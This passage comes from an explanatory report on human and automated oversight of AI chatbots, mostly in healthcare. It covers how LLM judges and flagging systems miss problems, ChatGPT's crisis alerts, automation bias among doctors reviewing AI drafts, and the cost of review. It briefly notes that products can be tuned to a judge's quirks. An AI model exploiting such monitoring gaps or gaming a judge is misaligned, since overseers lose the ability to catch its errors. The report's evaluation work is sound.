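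### How to choose the sample

Reviewers at Grow Therapy confirmed low quality about four times as often in conversations that the automated judge had flagged as in those it had not. This makes flags a good way to find problems quickly, but most of the problems may still be elsewhere. If the judge flags a share *f* of all conversations, the flagged ones contain

4*f* / (1 + 3*f*)

of the problems. When *f* is 5%, that is only 17%, and the judge would have to flag a fifth of all conversations to capture half. Scult and colleagues say that the flags capture a "substantial proportion" of quality concerns, which is hard to assess without knowing *f*.

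A team that reads only flagged conversations can learn how many flags are false alarms, but not how many problems the flagging misses, because those are all in conversations nobody opens. Reading more flagged conversations doesn't help, and the flag count may even look reassuring, because a model that misses more problems also raises fewer flags.

Experts can estimate how many serious problems a model misses by reading a random sample of the conversations it did not flag. Suppose a service has 10,000 conversations in a month and its model flags 500. Experts read all 500 and find 100 with serious problems. They also read 500 of the 9,500 unflagged conversations, chosen at random, and find five with serious problems. Since they read one in every 19 unflagged conversations, the model probably missed about 95 with serious problems and caught about half of the total.

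This estimate is rough because it is based on only five problems in a sample of 500. The model could plausibly have missed anywhere from about 30 to 220 problems, so it may have caught between a third and three quarters of all problems. If the experts had found none in the sample, the upper bound on missed problems would still be nearly 60.

The team also has to weight the two groups when it reports an overall error rate. The experts found 105 problems in the 1,000 conversations they read, but 10.5% would be far too high an estimate for the whole service because they deliberately read the worst ones. The weighted estimate is 195 in 10,000, or just under 2%.

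Flo Health, which makes a women's health app, had people read all of its chatbot's replies for a while and so found out what its automated flags missed. *Safety-focused development and evaluation of an LLM sexual well-being chatbot for women* (McGee, Parsons and colleagues, 2026), written by the company's staff and consultants, describes the chatbot, Expert, and a second model, Critic, that flags Expert's bad replies. In tests on synthetic cases, Critic caught 95.76% of the problems. Flo Health then released Expert to about 3% of eligible users, and reviewers checked its replies daily until they had about 5,000.

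Clinicians judged 47 of 5,195 dialogues (0.90%) clinically inaccurate and none likely to cause major harm. But they found inaccurate and potentially unsafe replies that Critic had not consistently flagged, which they could discover only because they read more than what it flagged. McGee and colleagues concluded that they could not rely on Critic alone to choose what clinicians read.

For routine use, Flo Health planned to read flagged conversations plus a random 5% each week, up to 50. At the error rate in the trial, reviewers reading 50 random conversations a week would find one inaccurate reply about every two weeks. They would notice a sudden collapse in quality but could miss a modest decline for months. A fixed cap also covers a smaller share of conversations as the service grows. It would make sense to read more after any change to the model or its instructions.

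### Calibrating an automated judge

An automated judge is a language model that scores conversations against written criteria. It can read every conversation, which experts can't, but its scores mean little until somebody has compared them with expert ratings. Experts first write the criteria and rate a set of conversations without seeing the judge's scores. The team then compares the two sets of ratings, examines where they disagree, and revises the criteria or the threshold. It should test the revised judge on new conversations, since the judge may otherwise do well only on the examples used to revise it.

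Flo Health followed part of this procedure with Critic. For each of its rules, the medical and product teams wrote three pairs of good and bad replies, and gave Critic two pairs to learn from. They wanted Critic to catch at least 90% of the bad replies and to be right in more than 80% of its flags, and it met both targets. However, the test cases came from the same rules that Expert and Critic used, so they were unlikely to expose anything the rules had overlooked. Flo Health built Critic on a different underlying model from Expert's to avoid shared blind spots, but the shared rules could still create some.

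Simple agreement between the judge and the experts is a poor measure. If 98% of conversations are fine, a judge that approves all of them agrees with the experts 98% of the time but misses every bad one. Better measures are the share of bad conversations the judge flags (its sensitivity) and the share of good ones it passes (its specificity).

These two numbers also make it possible to correct the judge's totals. Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 97%, and flags 5% of all conversations. If *b* is the true share of bad conversations, then

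0.05 = 0.80*b* + 0.03(1 − *b*), so *b* ≈ 2.6%

The judge's raw figure is almost twice the true one, because good conversations are so common that wrongly flagging even a small share of them inflates the count. The correction fails if the judge's accuracy changes, for example when users bring up new subjects, so experts have to keep rating fresh samples.

Expert ratings are imperfect too. The raters who labelled earlier AMIE dialogues sometimes disagreed about what counted as medical advice, and no judge can match every expert when the experts disagree. If two clinicians rate the same conversation differently, they should agree on what the criterion means before anyone adjusts the model.

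A company takes a further risk when it uses the same judge to improve its product and to measure the improvement. Grow Therapy's judge scores new versions of the coach before launch and live conversations afterwards. Over time, the company could end up choosing versions that suit the judge's quirks. Scult and colleagues reduce this risk by having clinicians rate some of the same conversations.

### Handing a conversation to a person

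Escalation only works if the person who takes over knows what has happened. Suppose the online shop's chatbot tells a customer that she can return a sale item, and she later asks for a person because her refund hasn't arrived. The support agent needs to know the order details and what the chatbot promised. If he doesn't know about the promise, he will probably quote the normal policy, and she will have to argue her case from the beginning.

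A summary is quicker to read than the full transcript, but it can leave out a crucial detail, as g-AMIE's note did with the patient's abdominal pain. A sensible handover therefore gives the reason for the transfer and a short summary, with a link to the full transcript.

The company also has to decide what happens when no expert is free to review a draft. At the clinic, the software could hold a risky draft, tell the patient when a clinician will reply, and explain what to do if the problem gets worse.

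Grow Therapy's automatic pause takes effect at any hour, but only the therapist can lift it, and she may be asleep. A client whose midnight panic attack sets off a false alarm could lose access to the coach until morning. Lyra Health, an American company that provides mental health care through employers, keeps a care team on duty at all hours. According to Lyra's *What AI With “Human-in-the-Loop” Means at Lyra* (2026), its model sends signs of suicidal or violent thoughts straight to this team, which contacts the person and arranges further support. The company's own description includes no figures on response times or missed cases.

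#### Crisis alerts in ChatGPT

NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) estimates from OpenAI data that more than a million people a week discuss suicide or self-harm with ChatGPT. Spending 90 seconds on one conversation from each of them would take 25,000 hours a week, so OpenAI uses software to choose which conversations its reviewers see.

In May 2026, OpenAI began letting adults name a friend or relative whom it may alert in a crisis. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that automated monitoring looks for conversations that suggest a serious danger. ChatGPT then tells the user that it may notify the contact, and suggests ways to start a conversation with that person. A small team of trained reviewers assesses the case, and the contact gets a message only if they agree that the danger may be serious. OpenAI aims to complete this review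 in under an hour.

The launch announcement covered self-harm in general, but OpenAI's help page, *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, now describes the feature only in terms of suicide. The reviewers may read the conversation, while the contact learns only that suicide came up in a worrying way and that the user might need support. This protects the user's privacy but gives the contact little idea of what to say or how urgent the situation is. The page warns that the contact may be unavailable and that the feature is not an emergency service.

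Reviewers can stop a false alarm, but they can't find a crisis that the monitoring missed. An alert also goes out only if the user has already named a contact. As a hypothetical example, if the monitoring flagged 80% of genuine crises, reviewers confirmed 90% of those, and one user in ten had named a contact, an alert would go out in about 7% of crises. OpenAI told NPR that adoption was good but gave no numbers. NPR's reporter had used ChatGPT without learning of the feature, and a psychologist told NPR that people who have never spoken of their suicidal thoughts may be reluctant to sign up. The feature also doesn't work in voice conversations yet.

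Teenagers' accounts have a similar system if they are linked to a parent's account. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* describes alerting parents by email, text message and phone notification once human reviewers see signs of acute distress. OpenAI says it would rather raise some false alarms than stay silent. When it introduced the controls, it was still working out when to contact emergency services if it could not reach a parent.

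On October 7, 2026, Common Sense Media, a watchdog for children's media, published its tests of these alerts. Its researchers posed as teenagers on more than a dozen new accounts and discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for up to an hour. Only a handful of alerts reached the registered parent accounts, according to the L.A. Times' *ChatGPT’s teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds* (2026). OpenAI objects that much of the testing may have happened before the parental controls were fully active.

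If OpenAI is right, we can learn little from the low count about the monitoring or the reviewers. Even if it is wrong, we can't tell from the count alone whether the software failed to flag the conversations or the reviewers decided against an alert. Fixing the software would take a better model or a lower threshold, while fixing the review would take different instructions or more staff. OpenAI could settle this by publishing how many of the test conversations reached a reviewer.

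OpenAI handles threats to other people differently. *Helping people when they need it most*, an earlier statement of its policy, said that a small team reviews such conversations, can ban accounts and may refer an imminent threat to the police. At that time, OpenAI was not referring self-harm cases to the police, for privacy reasons. Its *Our commitment to community safety* adds that mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases, and that a user need not state a target, a method and a time for the danger to count as imminent.

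A reviewer's hardest decision may be whether a flagged conversation is alarming enough to justify calling the police. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised publicly in 2026 because the company had not alerted police to chat logs connected with the Tumbler Ridge shooting, according to Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms*. OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027 and update it every six months. The most useful figures it could include are the number of conversations the software flags, the share that reviewers confirm, and the results of a random check of unflagged conversations.

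## Do expert reviewers catch the AI's mistakes?

An expert can correct only the errors she notices, however the company chooses which conversations she reads. In the most direct test of whether experts notice errors, doctors missed most of them.

Biro and colleagues, writing in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025, asked 20 primary care doctors in the Baltimore and Washington area to review AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. The doctors could edit each draft before "sending" it to a fictitious patient. Four drafts contained serious errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes:

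- a misspelt medicine name
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug

In the PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 doctors missed, on average, two thirds of the faulty AI drafts. Each error got past at least 13 of them. Only one doctor corrected all four drafts, and only five noticed the error in the draft about a sick child.

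Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent the faulty drafts without any edits. At least 65% missed each error, so at least 20% must have edited something else in the draft and left the error in. A company that treats edits as proof that its reviewers are paying attention would count these doctors as attentive.

Afterwards, 90% of the doctors called the drafts trustworthy and 75% thought them safe to use, so surveying reviewers is a poor substitute for measuring the share of errors they catch.

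The study was small, and four other errors could have produced a quite different average. It was also a simulation, so missing an emergency harmed no patients. Four of the 18 drafts were faulty, which is a high error rate. If attention fades when errors are rare, doctors might do worse in a real service. All 20 doctors worked from drafts, so we can't tell how many would have made the same mistakes without AI. Some might have given outdated vaccine advice anyway.

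Doctors in real clinics also have more freedom to ignore a draft. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) summarises 23 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients. In one live deployment, clinicians at first used only 17.5% of the drafts and sent just 2.6% with little or no editing. Reviewers in the simulation behaved very differently, though a doctor who discards most drafts may still trust the ones she keeps. In another study, cancer specialists reviewed GPT-4's drafts for 100 invented patient messages, and about 7% of the drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death. Newer models may do better, but at that rate it would be alarming if reviewers caught only a third of the errors.

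### When researchers corrupt the advice

Biro and colleagues measured how often doctors missed errors, but not how much the AI's advice influenced them. Researchers can measure that influence by giving some professionals sound advice and others deliberately corrupted advice.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial run in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on language models that included how to evaluate the models' output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside the usual references. Half the doctors received the recommendations unaltered, while the other half received a version in which the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

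Doctors offered unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, against 73.3% for those offered corrupted advice. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 8.3 to 19.7. The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with corrupted advice. If these scores average all six cases, the difference was probably about twice as large on the three cases where the advice was corrupted. Participants did not have to look at the recommendations, but NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% did.

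The trial had no group working without ChatGPT, so part of the gap may reflect the benefit of good advice rather than the harm of bad advice. Other evidence suggests that bad advice does reduce accuracy. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which incorrect AI advice lowered accuracy well below the level reached without advice.

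These doctors were making a diagnosis with optional help from an AI, which differs from approving a message. A reviewer whose whole job is to check drafts might be more suspicious, but she can't ignore the AI, because she has to read its draft.

### Why reviewers miss errors

#### Automation bias

Automation bias, which the EU AI Act mentions by name, is the best-documented reason that reviewers miss the AI's mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the experiment with the clearest figures, by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists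 did better, but they still misrated most mammograms when the suggestion was wrong, with their accuracy falling from 82.3% to 45.5%.

In another experiment that Sánchez describes, the same incorrect advice reduced doctors' accuracy about as much when researchers attributed it to a human expert as when they attributed it to an AI system. Reminding reviewers that a computer wrote the draft may therefore do little by itself to help them catch its mistakes.

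Reviewers defer more when an answer is hard to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. The medical findings may therefore not apply in fields where answers are easier to check. A support agent who doubts a chatbot's promise of a refund can look up the refund policy, and Eedi's tutors had the correct solution to each maths problem. Such reviewers may well catch more errors than doctors do, although the tutors' catch rate in the Eedi trial is unknown.

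Doctors also do better when they can see the evidence directly. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of electrocardiograms that a computer had wrongly read as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians, who could look at the trace themselves, rejected the wrong reading in three quarters of cases. Even so, 10% of the patients received unnecessary heart rhythm drugs and blood thinners.

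#### Fading attention

People who watch for something rare tend to stop looking carefully. At the hypothetical clinic, where the AI drafts 30 replies an hour, a 1% error rate means the clinician gets a bad draft about every 3 hours and 20 minutes. At 0.1%, she gets one about every 33 hours, or roughly once every four full working days. Between errors, she could approve every draft without reading it and let no mistakes through.

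According to Medical Economics, Biro and colleagues suggest that this kind of fading attention contributed to their results, because most of the drafts were sound. Their suggestion is reasonable, but they didn't vary the error rate. Researchers could test it by giving similar reviewers the same faulty drafts, mixed in with either 20 or 2,000 good ones, and comparing how many faulty drafts each group catches.

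#### Time pressure

The evidence that time pressure makes reviewers miss mistakes is also indirect. Sánchez notes that vigilance declines with fatigue, interruptions and heavy caseloads, and overworked doctors may welcome anything that empties the inbox. But the doctors in Pakistan had an average of 12.5 minutes for each case, and wrong advice still misled them. Giving the clinic's reviewer three minutes per draft instead of 90 seconds might help her look up a drug interaction, but only if she thinks to look.

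#### Omissions

An omission is harder to notice than a false statement because there is nothing on the screen to correct. To catch it, the reviewer has to know what should be there.

Omissions are also common. O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026), in *For the record*, reviewed software that drafts clinical notes from recorded consultations. They report that 1.47% of the sentences in the notes contained invented content and that 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts were omitted. Of the invented sentences, 44% could have caused major harm, compared with 16.7% of the omissions. Better models have not removed the problem. In a 2026 evaluation of summaries by Gemini 2.5 Pro, cited in *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?*, doctors found invented content in two of 100 summaries and omissions in 25.

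When an AI fails to flag a problem, reviewers can be more likely to miss it than if they had worked alone. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI failed to mark, their median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors. Still, a clinician who reads a tidy draft with no mention of blood thinners could similarly assume that no warning is needed.

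#### Loss of skill

An expert who reviews AI drafts all day gets less practice writing answers. Over time she may become a worse reviewer, because catching errors takes the same knowledge as writing answers.

The direct evidence comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. They looked only at procedures done without the AI. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of these procedures in the three months before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% in the three months after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

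As Sánchez points out, the study had no control group, and a change in the mix of patients or the season could explain some of the drop. We also don't know whether the drop lasted. Therapists and tutors may not lose skill at the same rate, since noticing a growth on a video is very different from judging a conversation. Working with AI could even improve their skills, as it may have for the Eedi tutors who said they had learned from LearnLM's drafts.

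### When a person and an AI do worse than one of them alone

A reviewer who misses every error only adds to the cost of the service, but one who changes good messages can make it worse than the AI alone. Many studies have compared people, AI and the two together, and their results help explain when review has this effect.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences with Hedges' *g*, the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.23).

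The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). When the AI outperformed people, adding a person made things worse than using the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). Two tasks from one set of experiments show the pattern:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
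| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust the AI and when to trust themselves. Participants who classified bird photographs seem to have accepted the AI's help mostly where they needed it. Those who judged hotel reviews could hardly tell fake from real, so they had no good way to know which of the AI's answers to overrule.

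Most of these experiments came before chatbots became common. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on human oversight of AI, points out that the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone showed no overall effect in either direction. Newer evidence suggests that the problem persists. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, cover 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.35). If scores follow a bell curve, −0.35 puts the average combined result at about the 36th percentile of the better performer's scores.

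The comparison with the better of the two rests on only 171 of the 1,955 measured effects, because most researchers didn't test the AI alone. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and people checked only 30 papers at each stage. The agreement with the earlier, hand-made analysis is reassuring, but a few misread studies could shift the exact figure. Results varied so widely between experiments that the average is a poor prediction for any one product.

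A trial by Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews, more closely resembles the work of the clinic's doctor. Fifty doctors worked through written cases, half of them with GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors may have asked it poor questions or rejected correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but the researchers didn't test either explanation. Medical Economics reports that people often override algorithmic advice even after learning that it is more accurate, and that highly trained experts do so most.

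Such results don't justify dismissing the clinic's reviewer. An experiment that gives the doctor and the AI the same case description doesn't measure the benefit of things only the doctor knows, such as what else the patient takes. She does better than the AI on questions that depend on that knowledge, even if the AI would score higher in an examination.

People and AI can also work well together when the AI's contribution is easy to check. In a Swedish breast-screening trial of more than 100,000 women, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 with standard reading, and their reading workload fell by 44%. Sánchez suggests this works because the software marks a spot on an image that the radiologist can look at. Checking a fluent diagnosis, by contrast, takes much the same reasoning as making one. This explanation fits the evidence, but nobody has tested it directly.

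### How many errors remain after review

Suppose an AI writes 10,000 replies and 1% are wrong. If reviewers catch 60% of the 100 errors, 40 remain. If they also introduce errors into 0.2% of the 9,900 correct replies, they add about 20 more. Users receive about 60 wrong replies instead of 100, so reviewers who catch 60% of the AI's errors reduce the total by only about 40%.

In general, if *e* is the AI's error rate, *c* the catch rate and *s* the share of good replies that reviewers spoil, the error rate after review is

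*e*(1 − *c*) + *s*(1 − *e*)

and review reduces the number of errors only if

*e* > *s* / (*c* + *s*)

With a catch rate of 60% and a spoiling rate of 0.2%, the AI's error rate has to exceed 0.33%. With a catch rate of one third, as in the study by Biro and colleagues, it has to exceed 0.6%. The table shows what this means for 10,000 replies:

| Wrong replies before review | Catch rate | Errors missed | Errors added | Wrong replies after review |
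|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60% | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| 100 | 33% | 67 | 20 | 87 |
| 30 | 60% | 12 | 20 | 32 |
| 30 | 33% | 20 | 20 | 40 |

In the last two rows, the AI is so accurate that reviewers add more errors than they remove. The problem could be worse than the table shows, because the catch rate may also fall as errors become rarer.

The spoiling rate of 0.2% is invented, and few companies are likely to know their own. The physicians' edits to g-AMIE's notes showed that the rate is not always zero. A company can measure its rate by having a second expert compare a random sample of edited replies with the original drafts, without knowing which is which.

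A simple count of errors also treats them all as equal, although catching one missed case of ketoacidosis far outweighs 20 slightly vague sentences. A sensible rule would let reviewers change anything that looks dangerous but discourage them from rewriting a reply just because they would have worded it differently.

### What helps reviewers catch more

#### Judging before reading the draft

An expert who has already formed an opinion is harder to mislead. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes an experiment in which people who saw the AI's recommendation before making their own judgment deferred to it more. This was true even of physicians, especially when the recommendation came with an explanation written by a language model.

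A reviewer who works out every answer herself saves little time by having a draft, but a shorter version of this step may be enough. The clinic's software could first show the patient's question and medication list, and ask the clinician to note the one or two things that a safe reply must contain. If she writes "on warfarin, no ibuprofen" before the draft appears, she is unlikely to approve a draft that allows ibuprofen. Comparing the draft with her note would also expose an omission. This suggestion is an inference from the experiment on the order of information, and has not been tested for reviewing messages.

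#### Marking doubtful drafts

Another remedy is to tell reviewers which drafts may be wrong. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this with 72 doctors with AI training. The doctors diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the advice on three of the cases contained deliberate errors. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and a score and a traffic light for each recommendation. The score was the average of ratings by three language models from different families.

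Doctors who saw these warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is the best evidence for any remedy discussed here, but the benefit could be quite small. The researchers tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so we don't know which of them helped.

The errors in the trial may have been unusually easy for the other models to detect. The researchers inserted them on purpose, so there was no particular reason for the three rating models to share them. In ordinary use, an AI often goes wrong because it lacks a fact or has learned a common misconception. Other models may make the same mistake, and the traffic light would then be green despite the error. The breast-screening readers overlooked cancers that the AI hadn't marked, which suggests that a wrong green light could be worse than no light.

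Showing the model's own confidence is simpler, but there is less evidence that it helps. In a 2024 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that it made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together.

#### Explanations and links to sources

The evidence on whether AI explanations help is mixed. The 2024 analysis found no significant benefit, while the 2026 one found that people gained more from AI when it explained itself. The later comparison was exploratory, and the studies with explanations may have differed from those without them in other ways. Sánchez warns that a persuasive explanation can increase a clinician's trust without helping them tell whether the AI is right. The physicians who deferred to explanations in the Columbia experiment are an example.

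A link to a source could work differently, because it lets the reviewer check a claim against something the AI did not write. If reviewers defer more when a claim is harder to check, a link to the drug interaction guide or to the relevant line in the patient's record should make them defer less. But the reviewer still has to click, and a link can only support what the draft says, so a draft that leaves out warfarin won't link to the warning about it.

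O'Kane and colleagues cite an encouraging case in which human review of speech recognition notes cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. Errors were common, which probably kept the reviewers alert, and a note was correct if it matched what the doctor had said. Reviewers of medical advice rarely have either advantage, but a company can at least show them the evidence on the same screen as the draft.

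#### Training

AI training did not stop corrupted advice from misleading the doctors in Pakistan. But every doctor in that trial had taken the course, so the researchers could not compare them with untrained doctors, and training may have reduced the effect. The doctors in the traffic-light trial had also had AI training, and the warnings still improved their scores. Training is therefore a sensible start, but a certificate is not evidence that a company's reviewers catch errors.

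#### Limits on workload

Capping the number of drafts reviewers check per hour, or giving them a break after a long run of drafts, would address fatigue and haste. The case for a cap rests on what we know about vigilance in general, not on the experiments with language models above. A company could easily choose a limit that suits its budget and call it safe, so it should first compare how often reviewers catch mistakes early and late in a shift, and at different speeds.

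#### Planting test errors

To make that comparison, the company needs to know which drafts are wrong. It can plant faulty drafts among the real ones, as Biro and colleagues did. The software has to block any planted draft the reviewer approves, so that no patient receives it.

At two planted drafts a day, the clinic would have 100 results in 50 working days. If reviewers caught 60, the true catch rate would probably be between about 50% and 70%. With 20 planted drafts and 12 catches, it could be from about 36% to 81%, so a company should be cautious about judging an individual reviewer on a few misses.

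Regular planting might also keep reviewers attentive, because they would meet an error every day instead of every four days. The researchers above used planted errors to measure performance and did not test whether they improve it. If the company plants only misspelt drug names, reviewers will learn to look for those, so it should also include omissions, and errors that a reviewer can find only by opening the patient's record.

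Sánchez also proposes measuring how well clinicians perform without AI. The clinic could give its reviewers some messages without drafts and have a colleague mark their replies. This would show whether the reviewers' skills were slipping and give them practice writing the kind of replies they check.

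## What does expert review cost in time and money?

At the invented clinic, where the clinician earns 120 dollars an hour, a 90-second review costs 3 dollars. Whether review saves money depends on how the clinic handled replies before. If clinicians spent four minutes writing each reply themselves, a reply cost 8 dollars, so reviewing an AI draft instead saves 5 dollars. If the AI answered without review, each reply cost almost nothing, and review adds 3 dollars.

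Most research on how long expert review takes comes from hospitals, where clinicians were already answering patients' messages. It is therefore much better evidence of whether AI drafts speed up an existing job than of how much staff time it takes to add a reviewer to a chatbot.

### When a draft saves time

A draft saves the expert time only if

time to read the draft + time to check it + time to edit it < time to write the reply

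Careful review of a drafted answer mostly saves a clinician typing. She has to read the patient's question whether she writes the answer or reviews a draft, and she also has to check the patient's records either way, which people tend to forget. For a question about ibuprofen, for example, she has to open the patient's medication list in both cases. If reviewing is much faster than writing, she may have stopped opening the list.

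*Retrospective Comparative Analysis of Prostate Cancer In-Basket Messages* (2024) estimates that reviewing an AI reply takes 1.19 minutes. This covers only the time an average person needs to read the patient's message and the draft at 175 words a minute, not the time to check the draft. Also using staff estimates that drafts save a nurse about 5 minutes per message, the paper projects savings of at least 2.28 million dollars a year, but the study did not time nurses using the drafts.

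In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians reviewed AI-drafted reports on 24 cases. They changed only about 8% of the content but did not report significant time savings, which the paper attributes to the need to verify everything they were responsible for. Three physicians' impressions are weak evidence, but they are consistent with the condition above and suggest that even light editing can require a lot of checking.

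When experts are free to ignore a draft, they also lose time on the drafts they read and reject. If a clinician takes 10 seconds to read each draft and uses one in five, each draft she uses has to save her more than 50 seconds of other work for her to save time overall.

### What happened when hospitals introduced drafts

Uptake of AI-drafted replies to patients has been low in real hospitals. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analysed the computer logs of 75 health professionals at a large New York health system from October 2023 to August 2024. Staff could start from the draft, start from a blank page or use their usual reply window, according to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*. They used 19.4% of the drafts. Better instructions to the model raised use from 12% to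 20%. Physicians preferred short drafts, while support staff preferred more empathetic ones.

The software drafted a reply to every message, although staff never replied to 80% of them. If the 19.4% refers to messages that staff answered, which seems likely, they used only about one draft in 26. Glancing at each draft for three seconds would then take more than a minute for every draft used. The hospital could avoid much of this work by first predicting which messages need an answer.

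Turnaround was 6.76% shorter when staff used AI drafts, though they took slightly more steps in the inbox. NYU Tandon's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* puts the saving at about 20 seconds per message and warns that the mental effort of reviewing drafts may offset it. Twenty seconds is 6.76% of about five minutes, so "turnaround" probably means the time staff spend on a message, not how long the patient waits. Staff also chose when to use a draft, so they may have picked easy messages that would have been quick anyway.

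Two earlier pilots, both from the summer of 2023, found no clear saving. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) reports the one with the stronger design, at UC San Diego. It randomly assigned 52 volunteer doctors to get drafts immediately or three weeks later, while another 70 doctors worked without them. Across 10,679 replies, the drafts increased reading time by 21.8% (95% interval 5.2% to 41.0%). Writing time fell by 5.9%, which could be chance, and replies became 17.9% longer. In the group that started immediately, the median doctor spent about 5 seconds more reading and 5 to 10 seconds less writing per reply.

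One draft in that pilot suggested that a patient with elbow pain might need an x-ray or physical therapy. The doctor thought an x-ray was unlikely to show much and wanted to examine the elbow first. She kept the opening sentence, about the patient's knee, and rewrote the rest.

*Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) reports a five-week pilot with 162 clinicians at Stanford. The clinicians used 20% of the drafts on average, and their mean time per reply went from 260 to 268 seconds, a difference well within chance. But those who answered surveys before and after the pilot reported a much lighter mental load (47 on a 100-point scale, down from 61) and less exhaustion. The pilot had no control group, and fewer than half the clinicians completed both surveys. Still, drafts may make the job feel easier without making it faster,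 and a hospital might reasonably pay for that benefit.

The Stanford drafts came from GPT-4, so these figures are now mainly of historical interest, but the pattern has outlasted the model. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) covers 35 studies published from 2023 to 2025 on AI-drafted replies. In the live pilots, clinicians used few drafts, edited nearly all of those they used, and often felt relieved even though measured savings were inconsistent.

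### Counting edits is not timing doctors

Newer models might write drafts that need less work. In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) tested several, including Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Dartmouth College researchers had about 146,000 exchanges between patients and clinicians at a rural American health system. They trained smaller models on most of these and kept a few hundred for testing. To protect privacy, they tested the commercial models only on 100 partly synthetic messages.

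The method compares two texts. A clinician writes a reply, an AI drafts one to the same message, and a second model acts as judge. For each sentence the clinician wrote, the judge looks for matching content in the draft. If there is none, the clinician would have had to add that sentence. Anything left over in the draft is something she would have had to delete. This gives two numbers:

- recall, the share of the clinician's reply that the draft already contained
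- precision, the share of the draft that she would have kept

The researchers combine recall and precision into one score, their harmonic mean, which is low if either number is low. They interpret this score as the reduction in editing. The best commercial model, Gemini with extra guidance on what good replies contain, had a recall of 43%, a precision of 20% and a combined score of 26%.

When the researchers used one clinician's reply as a draft for another, it scored 24%, so Gemini's drafts, at 26%, were about as close to a given clinician's reply as a colleague's would be. The score probably exaggerates how much a doctor would edit, because she might well send a colleague's good answer even if she would have written something else. It also counts deletions as heavily as additions, although deleting a paragraph is much faster than writing one. But it leaves out the time spent checking the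 draft. Because these faults bias the score in different directions, there is no sound way to convert the 26% into minutes.

Seegmiller and colleagues don't claim to have measured working time, and the health system did not use their models on live messages. Shryock's *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one* (2026) nonetheless reported a 26% reduction in "editing time". The study also can't support the title of Dartmouth's own announcement, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), though the announcement's text leaves the measurement of actual editing time to future work.

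The announcement also quotes Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author, who says colleagues save about 25% of their time on shorter messages. He guesses that drafts won't bring a substantial benefit until doctors edit less than 30% of the content. Both figures are his impressions, which a timed trial could test.

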